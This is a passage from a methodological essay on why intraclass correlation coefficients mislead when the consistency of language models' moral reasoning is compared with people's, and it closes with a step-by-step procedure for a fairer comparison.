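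Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say they replicated this figure because their overall correlation was also 0.66, but the two numbers measure different things. Helzer and colleagues correlated averages over five dilemmas, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong averaged the correlations for single dilemmas. If they had correlated each person's average over their six dilemmas, the result would have been between 0.66 and 0.92, depending on how far the same people were utilitarian in every dilemma. Their participants may therefore have been steadier than those in the earlier study, or a seven-point scale may capture more than a yes-or-no answer.

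Converting the earlier figure of 0.66 for five dilemmas to a single dilemma gives 0.66/(5 − 4 × 0.66), or 0.28. As with a retest of the Defining Issues Test, this is an upper limit on the single-verdict ICC(3,1) if chance errors are unrelated. A person's verdict on one dilemma therefore only weakly predicts their verdict on another.

Helzer and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people are robustly consistent. In two further studies, with 130 and 327 adults, each person made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to shift utilitarian responses. People kept their standing relative to one another across the contexts, and the researchers describe the consistency of the aggregated decisions as nearly perfect.

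These findings are compatible. If an average of 32 judgments had a reliability of 0.95, a single judgment would have a reliability of 0.37. The consistency form of the intraclass correlation also measures only relative standing, which people could keep even if a new context made everybody more utilitarian. The results support a lasting individual difference, but they do not show that a person gives the same verdict from case to case.

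### Principled people with a low coefficient

People's verdicts vary widely from one dilemma to another. In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, the share of people who chose the utilitarian option ranged from 3% to 85%, depending on the vignette. These differences were consistent across samples, as the percentages for 18 vignettes had a correlation of 0.95 with those from an earlier group of participants.

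Acceptance rates varied widely across four of the vignettes, and this variation affects the ICC. Only 5% of people accepted the transplant, 15% accepted pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway tram, 40% accepted smothering a crying baby to keep a hiding group from being found, and 62% accepted diverting poisonous fumes towards one person to save several.

Imagine that everybody ranked the four acts in this order and differed only in where to draw the line. Anyone who accepted the transplant would then accept the other three, and anyone who accepted the footbridge would also accept the baby and the fumes. The percentages would divide people as follows:

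| Acts accepted | Share of people |
|---|---|
| All four | 5% |
| Footbridge, baby and fumes | 10% |
| Baby and fumes | 25% |
| Fumes only | 22% |
| None | 38% |

Each person in this group follows one rule, so a researcher who knew where someone drew the line could predict all four of their verdicts without error. Yet ICC(3,1) is only 0.40 and ICC(2,1) only 0.28, and these are the highest values possible for any arrangement of answers with these percentages.

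This is because a person who draws the line between two of the acts must give them different verdicts, and the ICC counts that difference as error. ICC(2,1) also counts as error the large gaps between the approval rates, which reflect how differently people in general regard the four acts. A seven-point scale would lose less information than yes or no, and four dilemmas with similar approval rates would allow a higher ICC.

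A human coefficient may therefore be low because people answer partly at random, as the retest results suggest, or because they respond to morally important features of each case. To show that a low value reflects sensitive reasoning, researchers have to distinguish between these explanations, which requires each person to judge each dilemma at least twice.

### Whether the human figure is below 0.60

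None of these studies reports an ICC with people in the rows and dilemmas in the columns, so the last column of the next table gives the single-dilemma ICC(3,1) that their published coefficients imply. ICC(2,1) would be lower wherever the dilemmas differ in their average ratings.

| Measure | Published coefficient | Implied value for one dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Justification Scale, care | Cronbach's alpha, 0.75 | 0.33 |
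| Moral Justification Scale, justice | Cronbach's alpha, 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Defining Issues Test, three dilemmas | Reliability of unstated kind, 0.70 | At most 0.44 |
| Defining Issues Test, six dilemmas | Reliability of unstated kind, 0.80 | At most 0.40 |
| Helzer and colleagues, yes-or-no verdicts | Retest correlation of five-dilemma averages, 0.66 | At most 0.28 |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, seven-point verdicts | Average retest correlation of single verdicts, 0.66 | At most about 0.65 |

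Five of the six rows fit "well below 0.60", and the last is compatible with it. The phrase is defensible as a rough guess about single answers from adults. However, the published coefficients in the first five rows are all above 0.60 because they describe totals or averages, so a reader who saw only those would reach the opposite conclusion about people.

The table also contains no stage scores from free answers, which is what Kasat and colleagues had for their models. The coefficient for the Moral Judgment Interview could easily be higher than 0.60, especially in a sample that runs from childhood to adulthood. The percentages that Kasat and colleagues give for human adults also suggest a higher figure. They imply that human scores across the six stages have a variance of 1.29. With a coefficient of 0.60, 40% of that variance, or 0.52, would be within a person. This would happen, for instance,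 if just over half of a person's answers fell one stage away from his usual one. A coefficient "well below 0.60" would require even more variation, which is hard to reconcile with Kohlberg's hard stages, though Rest's soft ones might allow it.

The missing coefficient for verdicts should be easy to calculate. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 people rate the same six dilemmas on the same scale, so the first round of ratings alone is enough to calculate ICC(2,1). The second round would show how much of the inconsistency is noise.

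## Comparing a model's coefficient with a human one

Kasat and colleagues contrast model coefficients above 0.90 with human coefficients that "typically fall well below 0.60". The human figure appears in a chart caption, without a source. Their limitations section refers to "the human ICC studies we cite", but the reference list contains no study of how reliable people's stage scores are. The Moral Machine experiment, which they use as a human baseline, collected verdicts rather than stage scores, so it cannot show how reliable those scores are.

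Based on coefficients for questionnaires and verdicts, a human value below 0.60 is plausible for a single dilemma. But it can be meaningfully compared with a model's value only if both come from the same kind of table. Otherwise, the two could differ because of who the respondents were, how much they differed from one another, who scored the answers, which dilemmas they faced and which formula the researchers used.

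### One model and many people

A human ICC normally describes a group of people, with each person as a row, but Kasat and colleagues report a coefficient for each model. The human equivalent would be a coefficient for each person, for instance with three phrasings of the question as rows and six dilemmas as columns. None of the human studies in the previous section reports a coefficient of this kind.

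Their appendix puts 13 models in the rows, which is closer to the layout of a human study. But the models come from only six developers, and Alibaba made four of the models. Like a survey of 13 people from six families, this sample would probably be a poor guide to how much models differ in general.

Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, show how easily a reader can confuse a respondent with a population. They gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios that Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies, with the same wording and options. In a three-choice trolley problem, both chatbots chose to flip a switch to divert the trolley. Among the bilinguals, 34% made that choice, 26.9% chose to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and 39.2% chose to do nothing.

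Each chatbot gave one answer, as each person did. Two people picked at random from this sample would give the same answer about 34% of the time, so a match between two chatbots is weak evidence that models are more alike than people. It is no evidence about whether either chatbot treats different dilemmas alike. In their tables, Barabadi and colleagues print "100%" beside each chatbot's choice, which could be misread as a unanimous group but represents a single reply.

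The chatbots did disagree elsewhere. Asked how moral it would be to swerve a car into an elderly woman to save a mother and her children, ChatGPT answered 3 and Claude Sonnet 6, on a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). Choices also differed between versions of the same chatbot. ChatGPT 4 and 5 made the same choice in 82.4% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 did so in 70.6%.

Running one model many times also differs from sampling many people. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* reports the results of running a moral competence test 100 times on two versions of ChatGPT. The average scores were 29.03 for version 4.0 and 19.32 for version 3.5, both with standard deviations of about 11. These standard deviations measure how much each version's score varied between runs, whereas one from a human sample would mainly measure how much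 people differ from one another, so the two are not comparable.

### The steadier group can have the lower coefficient

Kasat and colleagues print enough human figures for an illustration. Their approximate stage percentages for adults give an average stage of 3.75 and a variance of 1.288. They also mark a human standard deviation of about 0.75 on a chart of how much each model's own scores vary. They don't say what the 0.75 measures, but it belongs on that chart only if it describes variation within a person.

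On that reading, the variance within people is 0.75², or 0.563. Subtracting it from the total leaves the variance between people:

1.288 − 0.563 = 0.725

ICC = 0.725 / 1.288 = 0.56

The models' coefficient, recalculated earlier from the published tables, is about 0.20. The first two rows of the next table compare the groups as they are. The last two swap the groups' between-respondent variances and keep everything else the same.

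| Group | Variance between respondents | Variance within respondents | Standard deviation within respondents | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.725 | 0.563 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Models | 0.055 | 0.221 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Models, with the people's spread | 0.725 | 0.221 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| People, with the models' spread | 0.055 | 0.563 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

The models have a lower ICC than people, even though a typical model's scores stay closer to its own average than a typical person's do (0.47 of a stage against 0.75). This is because the models' averages all lie between 5 and 6, whereas people range over the whole scale. Using the ICC as a measure of rigidity would therefore misleadingly suggest that people are more rigid than the models.

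Even if the models' usual stages were as spread out as the people's, their coefficient would be only 0.77. To reach 0.90 with the same variation within models, their usual stages would need a standard deviation of 1.4, which is impossible when nearly all the scores are 5s and 6s.

The ranking holds even if the 0.75 is the standard deviation of people's average stages rather than the standard deviation within a person. The human ICC would then be 0.44 and the standard deviation within people 0.85, so people would still have both the higher ICC and the greater movement. The 0.75 cannot be the standard deviation of all human scores together, which is 1.13 when calculated from the percentages.

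Sampling error among the models is also unlikely to explain the gap. With 13 models and 18 scores each, the 95% interval around 0.20 runs from about 0.09 to 0.44, which is below the human value of 0.56. No interval can be calculated for the human value because it doesn't come from an identifiable sample. The percentages behind it are round numbers, and the standard deviation may come from different people, so 0.56 illustrates what the printed figures imply and should not be used as a new human benchmark.

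Comparing how much the scores of models and people vary also needs caution. The scores of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout have a standard deviation of about 0.65, not far below the human figure of 0.75, though Kasat and colleagues say that even the most variable model is considerably less sensitive to context than people are. Some of the models' steadiness could also come from the top of the scale, because a model that averages 5.5 has almost no room to move up, while a person who averages 3.75 can move two stages in either direction.

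### Different scorers, dilemmas and formulas

Trained people scored Kohlberg's interviews, whereas an LLM judge scored the models' answers. Disagreement among human scorers adds error that lowers a human coefficient, but a judge that always makes the same mistake adds no such error.

Suppose a group of people and a group of models both have a variance of 0.7 between respondents and 0.3 within respondents. If an LLM judge scores the models without random error, their ICC is 0.70. If human scorers add random error with a variance of 0.3, the people's ICC is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. The gap comes entirely from the scoring, because the respondents are equally consistent in both groups.

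We should expect this kind of error when people code moral language. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* reports significant variation even among trained annotators who were looking for moral values in online posts, partly because writers often only imply those values. Posts are short, so people who score a full interview may be more consistent.

The dilemmas and the answer options can matter as much as the scorers. In the three-choice trolley problem, 26.9% of people pushed the man. When researchers asked a different group only whether they would push him, yes or no, 252 of 610 people (41%) said yes. Because the groups were different, the format may not explain the whole difference, but the two chatbots also changed their answers, and both refused to push when they couldn't choose the switch.

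Famous dilemmas probably appear many times in models' training data, which further complicates the comparison. MINT Lab describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues on whether models can identify and weigh the morally relevant facts of a case. Models generally did better than people without expertise on standard vignettes, but several did significantly worse than people on new ones in which the researchers had scattered the relevant facts among irrelevant details. If a human coefficient comes from unfamiliar stories and a model coefficient comes from the Heinz and trolley dilemmas, a difference between them could therefore reflect the dilemmas as well as the respondents.

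Kasat and colleagues say that their six dilemmas cover the same domains as the human studies. But two stories about property can raise quite different issues, so using the same domains is not equivalent to using the same stories.

They also do not state the form of the human coefficient, so readers cannot tell whether it matches the models' coefficient in form or in the number of scores averaged.

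### Comparisons on more equal terms

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two tests that psychologists had already used with people. In the first, respondents rate how relevant abstract considerations, such as whether someone acted unfairly, are to right and wrong. In the second, they rate the wrongness of 68 concrete violations, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers.

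The researchers call a respondent inconsistent for rating one item about fairness as vital and a similar item as irrelevant, and hypocritical for calling fairness vital in the abstract but seeing nothing wrong with cheating. The models' Cronbach's alphas within each test were similar to people's, but their abstract values predicted their concrete judgments much less well than people's did.

Nunes and colleagues found nothing unusual about the models when comparing alphas, but the second comparison shows a large difference. Restricted spread may account for some of it, because abstract values can explain differences in judgments only if respondents hold different values, and one model's values may hardly vary across repeated answers. The study is also dated, since both models are from 2023. Two others, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, produced no valid answers.

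A more recent study does not use a single human level. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, collected judgments on 4,407 statements from 2,046 people, each of whom saw 50. Participants said whether they agreed with each statement they saw and whether they thought most others would. The researchers asked 35 language models the same two questions.

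They first treated each model as one respondent. A model scored well if it agreed with the human majority and predicted that majority correctly. To compare it with a particular person, they recalculated its score on the 50 statements that person had seen. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5% of people, but 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median. This method handles the unit problem well because it ranks each model among individual people. A study of moral dilemmas could do the same with the standard deviation of each respondent's stage scores.

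Nguyen and colleagues treated each model as a population, so a 90% probability of "yes" counted as 90% of an imaginary group saying yes. They scored each statement by how widely the group agreed on it and how well its members predicted that agreement. When they split the real participants into random halves, the scores from the two halves correlated at 0.60. Scores from the best model populations correlated with the human scores at 0.43.

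The 0.60 happens to match the number in the claim by Kasat and colleagues, but its rows are statements, and it measures how closely one group of people reproduces another group's scores, not how consistent any one person is. Nguyen and colleagues use it as a baseline because noise in the human data limits how well anything can match those data.

However, 0.60 is probably too low a baseline for the models. It is the correlation between two halves of the human sample, while the models' scores were compared with those of the full sample. If the scores behave roughly like averages, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of 2 × 0.60/1.60, or 0.75, between two full-size human samples. The best models, at 0.43, would then be further from the human level than a comparison with 0.60 suggests.

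### Whether simulated people can fill the rows

To get many rows from one model, a researcher could ask it to answer as a series of personas, each a short description of an imaginary respondent, and record one row per persona. Wu and Dreher (2026) tested this approach in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, with five models and two human samples of 125 and 742 people.

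Human participants and models judged a doctor who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They rated the doctor's character and four possible motives, including duty, a wish to help and hostility. Each model supplied 200 simulated respondents for each version of the story and each human sample. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), each simulated respondent was a separate request that assigned the model an age, a gender and a student status, drawn at random to match the human sample. For example, the first respondent was a 32-year-old female student.

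Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 for people and from 0.82 to 0.99 for the models. But the answers behind those similar coefficients differed in several ways:

- People thought that a doctor who reported the fraud was no more eager to help others than one who kept silent. Every model rated the reporting doctor higher on this motive, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale.
- The two human samples, which differed in age, recruitment and the framing of the story, were 0.34 points apart in how strongly they attributed the doctor's conduct to duty. The corresponding difference in the models was never more than 0.07 points in either direction.
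- A difference of 15.7 years in the personas' age changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points.
- Gemini-2.5-Pro gave all its simulated respondents the same duty score in two of the four versions, so that score has no variance there and no coefficient is possible.

Wu and Dreher rightly caution that high internal consistency is not enough to show that a model answers as people do. Alpha is high when respondents give similar ratings to items about the same motive, and a model can do that just by detecting that the items mean nearly the same thing.

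Other research also finds that models vary too little. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) both cite earlier evidence that models' answers vary little, and the first adds that models exaggerate majority views. Nguyen and colleagues found that many of their simulated populations were almost unanimous, because the models gave "yes" or "no" a probability close to 1. If such respondents were the rows of an ICC table, the variance between them would be far too small.

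Personas affect judgments more when their descriptions bear more directly on morality. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models judged everyday conflicts while playing assigned personas. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least, and authoritarian-right personas the most. Conservative personas also put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity than liberal ones.

Using personas to add spread to a model's scores lets the researcher determine the coefficient. Suppose the scores have a variance of 0.22 within each persona and the dilemmas do not differ in average score. If all the personas have the same usual stage, the ICC is 0. If half of them score one stage higher than the other half, it is 0.53, and if the gap is two stages, it is 0.82. The variance within each persona is the same in all three cases, so the ICC changes only because the researcher chose different personas.

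A high correlation with average human judgments does not establish that a model can replace human participants. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recounts an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's, then argues against using models as substitutes for participants. Ohio State University describes a similar comparison with 940 people in *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). ChatGPT's ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations.

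Even if a model's average judgments matched people's perfectly, they could not be used to calculate a human ICC, because averaging removes the differences between people that an ICC needs. Personas can show whether a model's stage of moral reasoning changes when it plays somebody else, but they cannot supply the variance of a human population, so a human benchmark must still come from human participants.

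### A procedure for a fair comparison

The following steps would give a direct test of whether models change their reasoning less than people do.

1. **State the question.** "Do models change stage from one dilemma to another less than people do?" is a question about movement within respondents. "Can a single dilemma tell respondents apart?" is a question about reliability, and only the second calls for an ICC. Researchers should also say in advance what result would count against their claim.

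2. **Fix the targets and raters.** One table should have people in the rows and the other should have models, with dilemmas in the columns of both. Runs and personas do not count as extra respondents. The report should describe the people's ages, education and language, and list the exact version of every model.

3. **Give everyone the same dilemmas.** People and models need the same wording, options and limit on length. If an interviewer asks people follow-up questions, the models should get them too. The set should include new stories as well as famous ones, and some of the answers should fall below the top stages so that a ceiling doesn't hide movement.

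4. **Score blind, with the same judges.** Every judge should score answers from both groups in a random order, without knowing which are which. Removing the labels is not enough. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that people correctly identified the source of a justification 64% of the time with one GPT-3.5 model and 71% with another. They were also less likely to agree with a judgment if they believed that it came from AI, whether or not it did. Length, typing errors and first-person pronouns influenced their guesses. Researchers can correct the spelling and limit the length, then ask the judges to guess each source after they have finished scoring. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, used this order with 299 US adults, who rated moral evaluations before trying to tell which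 came from GPT-4. If a judge's guesses predict the stage scores within each group, the scoring was probably not neutral.

5. **Repeat the answers.** Each model should answer every dilemma several times in separate conversations, and each person should answer again after a week or so, with names and minor details changed. The two kinds of repetition are not identical, because a person may remember the first answer or have thought about it since. But without repetition, nobody can separate a response to the dilemma from chance.

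6. **Report the variance components with intervals.** Both groups need separate estimates for respondents, dilemmas, the interaction between the two, repetition and judges. One way to obtain intervals is to resample the respondents many times and recalculate the components. For models, it is safer to resample whole developers, since models from the same company may resemble one another. With six developers the intervals will be wide, but they will give a more honest picture of how little 13 models can show about models in general.

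7. **Compare movement within respondents first.** For each respondent, average the repeated scores on each dilemma and calculate the variance of those averages. Then subtract the part due to chance:

   movement = variance of dilemma averages − (repetition variance / number of repetitions)

If the averages of two answers per dilemma have a variance of 0.46, and the repetition variance is 0.20, subtracting half the repetition variance leaves 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6 of a stage. Each model's standard deviation can then be placed in the distribution of human values, as in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. People who also average between Stages 5 and 6 are the best comparison, because the top of the scale restricts their scores in the same way. The two ICCs come last, each reported with the between-respondent variance used to calculate it.
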